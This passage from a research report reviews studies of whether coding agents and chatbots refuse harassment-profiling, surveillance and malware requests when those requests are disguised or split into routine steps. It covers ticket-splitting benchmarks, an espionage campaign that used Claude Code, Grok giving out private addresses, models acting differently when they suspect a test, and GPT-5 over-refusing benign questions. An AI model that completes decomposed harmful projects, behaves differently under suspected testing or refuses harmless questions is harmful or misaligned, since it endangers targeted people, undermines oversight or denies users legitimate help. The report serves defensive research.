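None of these tests exactly reproduces what a customer uses. Anthropic ran its models inside Claude Code but without the classifiers that normally accompany them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues queried the models outside a coding agent, though their results include the effects of any filter that a company had built into its service. Hall gave his models no standing instructions, whereas commercial coding agents usually have long ones. Such instructions could make an agent more careful, by telling it what to decline, or more compliant,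 by telling it to concentrate on the programming.

### Who scored the answers, and whether they would have helped

Anthropic tested its own models. Hall used AI models as judges and planned to check a sample of their scores against human judgements before submitting the work for peer review. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had tried AI judges before training their classifier, and found that the results depended on the model and the wording of the instructions. Some models refused to classify harmful responses.

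Judging errors probably couldn't explain the largest change Hall found, in which Claude and GPT-5.4 went from resisting every request to resisting almost none. Such errors matter more for small differences, such as the slight rise in compliance with euphemistic requests. A judge that saw a clean bug fix might also miss a mild objection beside it, or count a brief warning as real resistance.

Warnings make it harder to compare the studies. Al-Kaswan and colleagues count an answer with a warning as harmful, because the user still has the answer and may ignore the warning. That reasoning is even stronger for coding agents, since the finished program stays on the user's computer even if the agent gives a warning in the conversation. But a warning can be useful if the agent gives it before doing the work, when the user still has to respond. Researchers who record only whether the agent refused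 would miss this difference in timing.

A model may also behave differently because it classifies a situation as a likely test. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The company investigated conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some cases, the model appeared to classify the situation as fake and as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In others, it appeared to classify the situation as a test, didn't mention this, and behaved well.

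The first pattern would make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the second might make it look safer. Anthropic doesn't say how common either is, and it looked only at conversations that had already caused concern, so the findings can't be used to correct a refusal rate. They do raise a doubt about Hall's codebases, because files with an openly authoritarian purpose may look artificial to a model, and it has less reason to refuse if nobody seems likely to get hurt. A real harasser's files would contain an actual person's posts and look more convincing.

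Refusal rates are also a poor measure of how much help the user received. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured whether models were willing to answer, so a harmful program that didn't work counted the same as one that did. Anthropic makes a related point about an automated audit in which AI investigators tried to get Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to help with misuse. The company says that scores as low as the ones it reports mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, not how serious that help would be.

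A competent programmer could make most of the edits in Hall's examples without help. A model that makes a hundred such edits may help an authoritarian government less than one that designs a single surveillance system. Harassment profiling could involve either kind of help. An agent that corrects the date order in an existing profile adds very little, but one that writes the entire data collection script for a harasser who can't program may do most of the profiling.

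## What happens when a harmful project is divided into ordinary steps?

In Hall's test, the evidence of harm was in the files the models were editing. Someone who divides a project can keep much of that evidence from the agent by asking for one piece at a time without explaining how the pieces fit together. In the largest test of coding agents on divided projects, the agents refused almost none of the pieces. Many still built the whole harmful project even when they could remember every earlier request.

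A safety check that looks at each request alone can be right every time and still let the project through. Suppose a harasser divides his project into five requests, and the check has an independent 2% chance of flagging each one. These numbers are invented. The chance that it flags at least one request is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

The check would therefore catch about 10% of such projects. If it also flagged 2% of innocent requests, it would stop an archivist's five-step project just as often, so a flag would be no evidence of harassment.

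Real steps are not independent, because the same check looks at similar work each time. If it misses the danger in one request, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose one five-step harassment project in ten contains a clue that gives every step a 20% chance of a flag, and the other nine contain nothing the check reacts to. The average is still 2% per step, but the check now catches only about 7% of projects. If it flagged either every step of a project or none, with the same average, it would catch 2%. It can't catch more than 10%, the sum of the five 2% chances, however the flags are related.

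Independence between steps is therefore close to the best case for a company trying to catch these projects. To catch more of them, it has to raise the chance of a flag at individual steps. One way is to check each request alongside the earlier ones, since a fifth request may look quite different when read with the first four.

A flag also has to lead to action. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial operation to manipulate elections in Malaysia. Claude refused several requests, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

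In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) assembled 253 harmful tasks for AI agents with office tools, such as databases, file storage and messaging. They had a language model divide each task into smaller ones, six on average, and showed each small task on its own to three guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled about 97% of the small tasks harmless. If flags on different steps were independent, a six-step project would have about a 17% chance of being flagged at least once.

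Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks so that the parts would look harmless, so the guards' verdict mostly confirms that the design worked. The agents' behaviour is more informative. The leading commercial agents often refused the undivided tasks but very rarely refused the parts, and they often completed the harmful project.

### Three routine tickets

Steinberg and Gal ran a similar test on coding agents in *MOSAIC-Bench* (May 2026, revised September 2026). Each of the benchmark's 199 projects adds a security flaw to a web application through three tickets, the short written tasks that software teams use to assign work. No ticket mentions the flaw, and the application is still safe after the first two. Five experienced programmers read the tickets for the 21 projects that AI reviewers had missed most often, and found few of them suspicious.

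Steinberg and Gal scored each project by running the finished application and attacking it with a program, so the score didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. They also repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand, and all 100 worked.

The agents got each ticket in a new session. They could see the code they had written for earlier tickets, but not the earlier conversations. The test represents an attack by somebody who can add tickets to a company's work list, such as a dishonest employee. The person running the agent may know no more about the plan than the agent does.

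Nine agents from six companies took part. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of producing a working security flaw, at 53.3% of projects, and GPT-5.3 had the highest, at 85.9%. The agents handled more than 5,000 tickets and refused two, both from the same project.

Four of the agents also received the whole change as a single request. GPT-5.3 produced the flaw in 20.4% of projects, GPT-5.4 in 9.3%, Opus 4.6 in 1.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The Claude models refused between 78% and 89% of these requests. The GPT models more often did the work but wrote a safe version, so counting only refusals would miss this defence.

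Unlike the tickets, the single request also described how the finished software should behave. One refusal from Opus 4.6 cited the user's explicit request for a security vulnerability. Some of the difference in responses may come from spelling out the result rather than from putting everything in one message.

The success rates also don't apply to programming tickets in general, because Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate projects and kept only those that met their conditions, one of which was that the attack worked reliably. Newer models have since replaced several of the agents they tested.

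### When the agent remembers every ticket

Steinberg and Gal gave the agents the three tickets one after another in a single session, so that they could remember them all. This should have solved the problem if the agents failed only because they couldn't see how the tickets fitted together. The table shows how often the four agents produced a working flaw under the original arrangement and after a direct request, and how far the original rate fell when they remembered all three tickets. The last column gives that fall as a share of the gap between the original and direct-request rates.

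| Agent | Three separate sessions | One direct request | Fall with full memory | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 85.9% | 20.4% | 22.6 points | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 9.3% | 2.0 points | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 0% | 15.4 points | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 1.9% | 10.4 points | 20% |

Steinberg and Gal say that full memory closed only about half of the gap at the median, but their figures for these four agents imply that it closed between 4% and 35%. The Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed. Either way, missing context explains only part of the failure, and giving agents a better memory would leave much of the problem unsolved.

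An agent that remembers all three tickets still has to work out, unprompted and while writing code, what they add up to. It may be unable to do so, or it may be able to but never try. Of the three explanations for lost refusals, inability would in a sense still fit a lack of information, while never trying would point to the agent's training or to pressure to finish.

These results seem to conflict with Hall's finding that spreading a request over several turns made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that a conversation about watching dissidents eventually reveals its subject, while a series of software tickets may never do so.

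### Reviewers who see the combined result

Software teams usually review changes before accepting them, and many now use AI models as reviewers. Steinberg and Gal showed ten reviewer models the combined changes from all three tickets and asked for an ordinary review. On average, the reviewers approved 24.8% of the vulnerable results. Gemini 3 Flash approved the fewest (9.5%) and a version of Grok 4.20 the most (38.2%). When the reviewers could also search the rest of the program, the average fell to 16.4%.

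Changing the reviewers' instructions helped more. Steinberg and Gal told four of the ten reviewers, along with a small open-weight model called Gemma-4-E4B-it, to act as security testers and look for a specific attack that the code changes made possible. These five approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the vulnerable results. Gemma had approved about 60% in an ordinary review of the same changes, but with the new instructions it caught 88.4%, at about a tenth of a cent per review.

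These results suggest that the agents often could have recognised the danger. Sonnet 4.6 produced an exploitable flaw in 58.8% of the projects, but when told to look for an attack, it approved only 3.0% of the vulnerable results. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer sees all the changes at once and knows what to look for. Still, much of the failure seems to come from agents not checking the combined effect of their changes.

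Steinberg and Gal measured how often the small reviewer raised false alarms by giving it 608 real changes that eight open-source projects had accepted in 2025. It rejected 4.6% of them. The rate was zero for two projects and 12% for another. If one change in 1,000 were malicious, a reviewer with these error rates would raise about 52 false alarms for every malicious change it caught. A software team might accept that, because the reviewer has to name a specific attack and a programmer can check whether it works.

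Attackers might do better if they knew that a reviewer was looking for an attack. Steinberg and Gal selected their projects using ordinary reviews, so nobody had designed the tickets to get past that kind of reviewer.

### Training on divided requests

An earlier study also found that models can lose track of a harmful purpose even with access to the whole conversation. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) created more than 10,000 requests for 13 kinds of malicious software, including spyware and ransomware. Some requests were made in one message. Others were divided into as many as five messages, which often became more suspicious as the conversation went on.

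On the two test sets, commercial models refused between 13.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 54.5% (Amazon Nova Pro) of the requests on average. Open-weight models refused between 2.5% and 49.0%. Some models refused divided requests much less often than single ones. The refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for GPT-4o and 54.1 points lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight model built for programming.

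These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. About half of the divided requests also contained wording meant to get past safeguards, so division wasn't the only thing making refusal harder. Zhou and colleagues counted even partial or indirect help as a failure and didn't run the code to see whether it worked.

They also trained nine open-weight models on examples from their collection, mixed with ordinary programming tasks. Refusal rates rose by 17 to 31 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rate went from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its average score on standard programming exercises fell only from 80.1 to 79.3. Without this training, instructing the same model to put safety first raised its refusal rate to 56.3%.

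The improvement extended to malware that lies dormant until some event triggers it, a type the researchers had left out of the training examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B refused 71% of those requests, up from 38%. Models can therefore learn something general about harmful conversations, which supports the view that uneven training causes part of the problem.

Zhou and colleagues provide less information about the drawbacks of this training. Standard programming exercises contain little that resembles an attack, so a model could do well on them and still refuse to help many legitimate security researchers. In their published conversations, the trained model helped with the early, innocent steps and refused once the purpose became explicit, but a harasser using a coding agent may never make the purpose explicit.

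### An espionage campaign

Real attackers also divide their work into ordinary steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

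The group used its own software to give Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, without revealing their wider purpose. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms and to be running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

The operation combined task decomposition with benign framing, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a capable group thought dividing the work was worth the effort and got real results with it. Since Anthropic can only describe campaigns it has found, the case is weak evidence of how often the method works or how many other campaigns have gone unnoticed.

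Sustained activity, rather than any single task, eventually exposed the group. In a correction to its summary of the case, Anthropic said that Claude had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. After detecting the activity, the company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

Attackers with fewer resources have since adopted the same method. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that the method has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for computer-security violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users used to differ from low-risk ones in technical skill, but now differ in how they coordinate AI tasks.

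### What carries over to profiling

Nearly all of this evidence concerns insecure software, malware or intrusion. Kothamasu and colleagues come closest to harassment profiling. They based their tasks on 101 templates, 13 of which concern personal targeting and harassment, such as doxxing employees and identifying whistleblowers. But their main finding pools this category with seven other kinds of harm, and almost half of the finished tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

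Checking each request alone should be a weak safeguard against harassment profiling too, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the project is for. Agents will probably also be slow to check whether a series of ordinary jobs adds up to a profile. But a harasser may have less need to divide the work, because a script that collects and sorts someone's posts is already a small, routine request.

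Late detection is less useful against profiling. In MOSAIC-Bench, an agent that refused the third ticket would have prevented the flaw completely, because the first two tickets did no harm. A profile, however, becomes useful to a harasser long before it is complete, so an agent that recognises his purpose only at the last step has already given him most of what he wanted.

The defences that worked for software are also hard to apply to profiling. The GPT models often responded to a direct request by writing a safe version of the program, but any script that sorts someone's posts by date well enough for an archivist would also work for a harasser. A reviewer can look for a specific attack because a security flaw is a defect whoever wrote the code. But a script that collects posts can always be misused, so a reviewer who checked for possible misuse would wrongly flag the archivist every time.

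Unlike the software tests, a profiling project has a particular person as its subject. A little evidence suggests that naming people can prompt a refusal. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda in the Central African Republic. Claude helped with much of this work, but refused a request to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator switched to anonymous sources. The request also made the intended harm plain, so the names may not have caused the refusal.

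A name is probably more useful for connecting requests than for judging them. Session-level monitoring could link several ordinary programming jobs because they all concern the same private individual. But the archivist and the woman checking her own posts also have projects that involve one name throughout. The name identifies the person the work is about but doesn't reveal why the user wants it. A reviewer who sees only the code may not even learn who that person is, because the name can be in the data instead.

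A private harasser also won't give himself away by the scale of his work, as the espionage group did. *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, an article about Anthropic's report in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, describes two linked Iranian units that used 16 Claude accounts and claimed to have surveilled or profiled 6,388 people in a year. Investigators can find a pattern across accounts in an operation of that size, but a man fixated on one writer might need only a few requests, sent at an ordinary pace from a single account.

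## What has been measured for harassment, profiling and doxxing requests?

No published study appears to have given a deployed coding agent the same harassment-profiling goal twice, once in plain words and once as a programming task, so nobody can say how much benign framing weakens the agent's refusals. Researchers have tested parts of the question by asking a chatbot for surveillance code, giving agents abusive messages to pass on, asking assistants to profile named people, and comparing conversation with tool use for other kinds of harm. They report refusal rates from 0% to 100%, and one study found that full range for the same model in different settings.

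### Surveillance requests to ChatGPT

The study that comes closest to testing a harasser's request for a script used a chatbot rather than a coding agent. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, sent 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website. To see what anyone could get for free, they stayed logged out, opened a new session for each request and used whatever model OpenAI offered first-time visitors, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. They piloted their requests in March 2026 and ran the final set in May.

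Half of the requests asked plainly for what the researchers wanted. The other half were adversarial, using methods that earlier research had found to get past safeguards, such as fictional settings and claims of authority. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of the 110 requests.

| Kind of request | Plain requests | Adversarial requests | Share that got substantive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several kinds of surveillance | 4 | 8 | 91.7% |
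| Planning surveillance infrastructure | 7 | 8 | 80.0% |
| Targeting individuals | 9 | 8 | 70.6% |
| Inferring private traits | 8 | 8 | 68.8% |
| Surveillance code | 9 | 8 | 64.7% |
| Planning automated surveillance | 7 | 8 | 53.3% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 11 | 7 | 44.4% |
| All requests | 55 | 55 | 66.4% |

Two of these categories bear directly on harassment profiling. The first, targeting individuals, includes profiling people, locating them and finding out who owns an anonymous account. The second, surveillance code, includes programs that collect information about people or monitor their communications. ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 17 requests in the first category and 11 of the 17 in the second, so it showed no sign of being more willing to help when the answer was a program.

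With so few requests, the rates are very uncertain. Even if the 17 requests for targeting individuals had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 87%. Hussain and Vincent instead developed their requests by trial and error, and they argue that no list could represent every possible surveillance request, so the rates describe their list and not ChatGPT in general.

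Some of the requests could also come from people doing legitimate work, such as an engineer designing a facial recognition system for several cameras. Al-Kaswan and colleagues discarded such ambiguous requests from their test of harmful programming. Including them makes the ChatGPT study more like the archivist's problem, but it also means a helpful answer isn't always a mistake. Hussain and Vincent sent no matching set of clearly legitimate requests, so they could not measure over-refusal.

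### Why the two sets of requests can't measure framing

ChatGPT helped with 60.0% of the plain requests and 72.7% of the adversarial ones. The two sets described different scenarios, so the difference may not be an effect of framing. Hussain and Vincent decided against writing each request both ways because they wanted to cover more scenarios and were not trying to compare techniques.

The sets also contained different mixtures of requests. The plain set had more of the disinformation requests that ChatGPT most often declined, and fewer of the combined requests that it nearly always helped with. If ChatGPT had helped with each category at the same rate in both sets, the mixture alone would have produced help rates of about 65% for the plain set and 68% for the adversarial set, a gap of roughly 3 percentage points out of the 13 observed. The wording may explain the rest, or the adversarial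 scenarios may have been easier to get help with for some other reason.

One part of the study did hold the scenario fixed. When ChatGPT declined a plain request, the researchers sent it again with a standard adversarial opening, and 8 of the 22 retries succeeded. But they didn't also retry these requests without the opening, and a model whose answers vary between attempts would have accepted some of them anyway. They also didn't add the opening to the 33 requests that had already succeeded, where it might have caused refusals. The 8 successes are therefore an upper limit on the opening's effect in that set.

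### How much help counts

One person judged all of ChatGPT's answers. Two AI judges, each tested with two versions of the instructions, agreed with that person on 84.5% to 95.5% of them. HarmBench, an automatic classifier with a stricter standard for what counts as help, flagged 10 of the 17 answers about targeting individuals, compared with the human judge's 12. It flagged only four of the nine answers to plain requests in that category.

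Hussain and Vincent recorded four cases, one of them on a retry, in which ChatGPT announced a refusal but supplied code anyway. They counted only one of the four as substantive help. They describe the code as a narrower but still harmful version of what they had asked for. That seems too harsh for at least one case, in which ChatGPT declined to identify undocumented immigrants and offered a way to produce anonymous totals from court records. Anonymous totals expose nobody, so this looks more like the safe alternative a developer would want.

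To score a coding agent's response, someone has to read the code and decide what it could do to a person. Counting only refusal phrases would miss a working program that came with a refusal, and counting any code as a failure would penalise a harmless substitute.

Hussain and Vincent leave testing agents to future work, but they recommend testing requests embedded in code, as Hall did in the Dictatorship Eval. On the ChatGPT website, a harasser would have to copy the program, run it and bring back any errors. A coding agent would do this for him, but it would also see his files, which might reveal his purpose, so its compliance rate could be higher or lower than ChatGPT's.

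### Harmless instructions and abusive material

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about agents. It tested agents that operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Each of its 300 tasks begins with a harmless instruction, and the danger lies in the material the agent handles or in the result of its work.

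Twelve of the tasks concern harassment. In one, a teacher asks the agent to copy feedback from a file into a comment on a student's essay, and the file contains insults. The agent doesn't have to collect anything about the student, so the task tests delivering abuse, not profiling. But as in a disguised profiling project, the instruction sounds routine and the evidence of harm is in a file.

Six open-weight models carried out the abuse in all 12 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nine and Claude Opus 4.5 in eight. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted a failure if the agent carried out the abuse even once, so the failure rate for a single attempt could be as low as a third of these figures. Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models.

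Opus 4.5 was generally safer than Sonnet 4.5. It failed half as often on misinformation, for example, but on harassment the two differed by only one task. Ding and colleagues read through Opus's work to find out why and saw that it had reproduced the abusive text before sending it, so it had read the text. They suggest that Opus treated sending the message as neutral delivery and applied its standards only to abuse it would have to write itself.

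If they are right, the same habit could affect profiling, because a script that sorts a writer's posts adds no hostile words. A profile could be even harder to recognise as harmful than an insult, since every post in it may be innocent.

Missing information can't explain how Opus handled the insults. Uneven training fits the result better, but 12 tasks are too few to show how widespread the problem is.

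### The same tasks with a malicious instruction

Ding and colleagues also rewrote the harmless instructions as openly malicious ones, leaving the tasks otherwise unchanged, and the Claude models did the harm much less often. This paired comparison, which the ChatGPT study lacks, shows that the wording of an instruction can change what an agent does with the same files.

The result is for all the kinds of harm combined, from phishing to malware, not for harassment alone. The agent also learned from the rewriting that the user meant harm, so some of the improvement reflects better information, and some may reflect a habit of reacting to hostile language.

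When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, whichever instruction they had received. Refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. Ding and colleagues conclude that these models check for danger when they first see a task and seldom check again. That is worrying for coding agents, which may not open the file that reveals the harmful purpose until much later. Pressure to finish could be one reason they don't refuse later, but they may just have stopped checking for danger.

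In another experiment, Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused when working alone, but had never refused when another model broke them into pieces and passed it the pieces. When they gave Sonnet the whole list of pieces at once, it did the harm in 34 of the 43, compared with 12 when they repeated the original instructions. When they asked it to work out from the list what the user wanted and then follow its own reconstruction, it did the harm in 37.

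The researchers picked tasks that the model had already failed to refuse when they were divided, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to tasks in general. But the result agrees with Steinberg and Gal's finding that an agent can see every piece of a task and still not recognize what the pieces do together. Sonnet's reconstructions evidently left out whatever had originally made it refuse.

Earlier tests of agents included harassment among openly harmful requests. AgentHarm, from 2024, has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, and SafeArena has 250 website tasks in five categories. OS-Harm has 150 desktop tasks, and Ding and colleagues reran it on the Claude 4.5 models. Sonnet did the harm in 9.0% of the OS-Harm tasks and Opus in 9.3%, compared with 73.0% and 48.0% of the tasks Ding and colleagues wrote with harmless instructions. These figures combine harassment with many other harms,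 so they don't give a rate for harassment. The two sets of tasks also differ in much more than wording, so the difference in results can't be read as the effect of disguising a request.

### Asking outright for a profile

Other researchers have asked AI systems directly for a profile of a named person. These requests have the same goal as the ones this report covers, but they usually don't involve programming or hide their purpose, so the results show how firmly the systems refuse before any disguise is added.

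Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how often AI systems refused to profile 30 consenting researchers. Refusal rates depended heavily on the setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests without web search and none when it could search and reason at length. It refused all of them as a deep research product, which searches and compiles a report on its own, but only about 3% inside the study's own profiling system. Qwen3 Coder, a model built for programming, refused 29 of the 30 requests without search and none with it.

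Chen and colleagues count any failure to answer as a refusal, which combines lack of information with concern for privacy. A model without search may have no information about a little-known researcher, and declining to answer is then the honest response. Fewer refusals with search therefore doesn't necessarily mean that search makes a model less cautious. Lack of information can't explain Gemini's refusals as a deep research product, because that product can search. Google may have trained or filtered it differently, or the product may have interpreted the task differently.

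The models in that study were already old when it appeared in May 2026. A later observation suggests that refusals may have increased. Lin, Pi and colleagues report in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research often refused direct requests for a person's profile in February 2026. Their study is unreviewed and describes the refusals without counting them, so it can't establish a trend.

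The researchers had consent from the people they wanted to profile, and said so in their requests. The assistants couldn't verify this, so the researchers were in the same position as the woman who wants to audit her own posts.

### Addresses and identities

Doxxing can require only a single fact, such as a home address. In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested whether xAI's chatbot Grok would provide people's addresses. According to Sherman, Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures, and current work addresses for four others, with very little resistance. The share of requests it tried to answer was probably higher than 10 in 33, since outdated or wrong addresses would also count as attempts to help.

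Sherman then asked four other chatbots, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, whether they could give him somebody's home address, and all refused at first. He had not named anyone, so they had no address to give, and the test provides little evidence of what they would have done with a real name. When he asked where else he could find such information, Gemini and ChatGPT told him in general terms. Gemini also named particular services without being asked, while ChatGPT named some only after a further question.

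The requests in the Grok test were not disguised. Benign framing makes little difference to a system that answers such requests, because it rarely refuses them anyway. A study of framing therefore has to report how often each system refuses the undisguised request. Otherwise, a system that complies with everything would show no framing effect and might look robust.

Agents with web search can also work out who somebody is from indirect clues. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) produced 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public information and told agents outright to identify each person. The five most successful set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. These figures count only correct identifications, so the agents must have attempted the task at least that often. Some of the models were from 2026, so recent models don't always refuse this task.

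When Wen and Li then added standing instructions to protect privacy, the share of correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the agents often carried on with the underlying work. Among the answers that withheld the name, 37% came from agents that had already found it, and 58% still described details that set the person apart.

Withholding a name from the final answer may protect a person when a chatbot has found it, but not when a coding agent has already saved its search results to a file. Researchers who test coding agents on profiling should therefore examine everything the agent has collected as well as its final answer, as Wen and Li recommend for search agents.

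They also describe research by Ko and colleagues (2026), who found that models can identify people during apparently harmless analysis, even when nobody has described the task as identification. This is close to what a harasser would want from presenting a request as benign. However, the research covers analysis rather than software, and an agent that identifies someone by accident has not necessarily missed a sign of bad intent.

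Training against such requests can also make a model refuse harmless ones. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5, working as a search agent, refused to answer questions about who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer, and on some tests GPT-5 did worse than a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

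GPT-5 refused questions with harmless answers, while Grok gave a stranger the addresses of people who had strong reasons to keep them private. The difference suggests that developers have set very different limits on what their models will answer. Neither test shows whether a model can distinguish a harasser from other users.

### The same request with and without tools

A direct test of framing would send the same request in two forms. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to five open-weight models twice, once as ordinary conversation and once with tools that could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked whether the model used a tool in a forbidden way.

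Their main measure looks only at harmful requests that the model had refused in conversation:

D = (refused in conversation, but led to a forbidden action with tools) / (refused in conversation)

D, the share of requests refused in conversation for which the model took a forbidden action when it had tools, ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in conversation, but took a forbidden action on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools.

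A low D doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. Command R seems to have been safer mainly because it seldom acted. It used a tool in response to only 11% of the harmful requests, but every time it did, the action was forbidden.

Gupta and colleagues also worded the conversational version and the version with tools differently, because the second had to mention the tools. The wording may account for some of the difference in behavior. D also counts switches in only one direction, from safe behavior in conversation to compliance with tools. A model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes accepts it would produce a positive D by chance, even if tools had no effect. Counting switches in the opposite direction would show how much of D was chance.

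To look for an explanation, the researchers compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and treated the average difference as a signal associated with refusal. When tools were available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal made a forbidden action more likely.

Artificially restoring the signal to its level in conversation eliminated between 13% and 90% of the forbidden actions, depending on the model. Mostly, the model stopped using tools altogether instead of choosing a safer action. The harm was meant to be the same in both forms, so these results support the idea that refusal training carries over unevenly from conversation to action. But the signal explains only part of the failure, and stopping all tool use would make a coding agent useless.

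None of the requests concerned harassment, although some of the forbidden actions involved other people's medical or educational records. The models had simple tools, no memory and no system for planning long jobs, so they were far less capable than a commercial coding agent.

Their design could still be used for the missing test, which would give a coding agent the same profiling goal as a plain request and as a programming task, and include harmless projects that need similar code. The test would need more examples than the 12 harassment tasks or 17 code requests in the studies above. With separate sets of requests for the two framings, about 80 in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 60%. Using the same requests in both forms would usually reduce that number. The people in the test profiles should be fictional or have given consent, so that nobody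 is harmed if the agent complies.

### The evidence side by side

| Study | System tested | Request | Was framing varied? | Result | Bearing on coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Vincent | ChatGPT's public website | Surveillance, including profiling and code | Yes, but with different scenarios | Substantive help with 66.4% overall, 70.6% for targeting individuals and 64.7% for code | A chatbot will often write such code, but the effects of framing and of working as an agent remain unknown |
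| Ding and colleagues | Agents operating desktop programs | Passing on abusive material | Yes, but reported for all harms together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 9 of 12 harassment tasks and Opus 4.5 failed 8 | An agent can read evidence of harassment and still finish a routine job |
| Chen and colleagues | Assistants and research products | Profiles of consenting researchers | No | Refusals from 0% to 100%, depending on model and setting | A model's refusals in one product may not predict its refusals in another |
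| Lin and colleagues | Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research | Profiles of consenting people | No | Frequent refusals, not counted | Assistants may refuse a plain request, which leaves room for a framing effect |
| Wen and Li | Agents with web search | Identifying interviewees | No, but they added privacy instructions | The best set-ups identified 47.0% to 48.3% | An agent may collect information that it declines to report |
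| Futurism, as reported by Sherman | Grok | Home addresses of private people | No | Correct current addresses for at least 10 of 33 | Some systems need no disguise, but this was a chatbot |
| Gupta and colleagues | Five open-weight models with tools | Harm in finance, healthcare, education and law | Yes, conversation compared with tools | 9.8% to 51.9% of refused requests led to a forbidden action | Refusals may not carry over to actions, but neither harassment nor coding agents were part of the test |

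## How much does an agent's refusal hinder someone set on harassment?

A refusal protects someone only if it changes what the harasser does next. He may give up, do the work by hand or find another tool.

One view is that refusals matter because they restore the effort that, as Sherman argued, used to protect people. AI reduces the time needed to unmask someone, and according to researchers cited in Mint's *Researchers warn AI models can successfully match anonymous internet users*, it now takes much less expertise too. If an agent declines to help, a casual abuser may lack the skill or patience to continue.

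The opposing view is that refusals change little, because the information is public and other tools exist. Barnett (2026), in *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that doxxers can often use legal and accessible means. If an ordinary search turns up someone's address, a harasser can find it without an agent's help.

Both views can be right about different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent refuses 100 harassers, of whom 60 are acting on impulse and 40 are determined. If half of the impulsive harassers and one in 20 of the determined ones give up, the refusals prevent 30 profiles by impulsive harassers and 2 by determined ones.

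In the earlier calculation, refusing ambiguous requests was worthwhile only if helping one harasser did at least 1,250 times as much damage as refusing one legitimate user. If a refusal prevents the damage only 32% of the time, the threshold rises to about 3,900. But legitimate users, such as the archivist, can also look for another tool. If refusals stop only 32% of them from getting what they need, the threshold falls back to 1,250. Alternatives therefore weaken the case for refusing only if harassers are more likely than legitimate users to find them.

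### What an investigation costs with an AI agent

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues measured how much effort AI can save. They built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and ran it on about 140 volunteers. They kept the agent's design private because of the risk of misuse, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

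They also hired three professional investigators and gave both the investigators and the agent 88 intrusive questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the volunteers lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including AI, and spent about four hours on each case.

| Who investigated | Average cost per case | Questions answered correctly |
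|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators | $284 | 55% |
| Agent with a small budget | $16 | About 55% |
| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one-eighteenth of the cost. But the comparison covers few people, and SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, explains that the investigators were at a disadvantage because they couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources.

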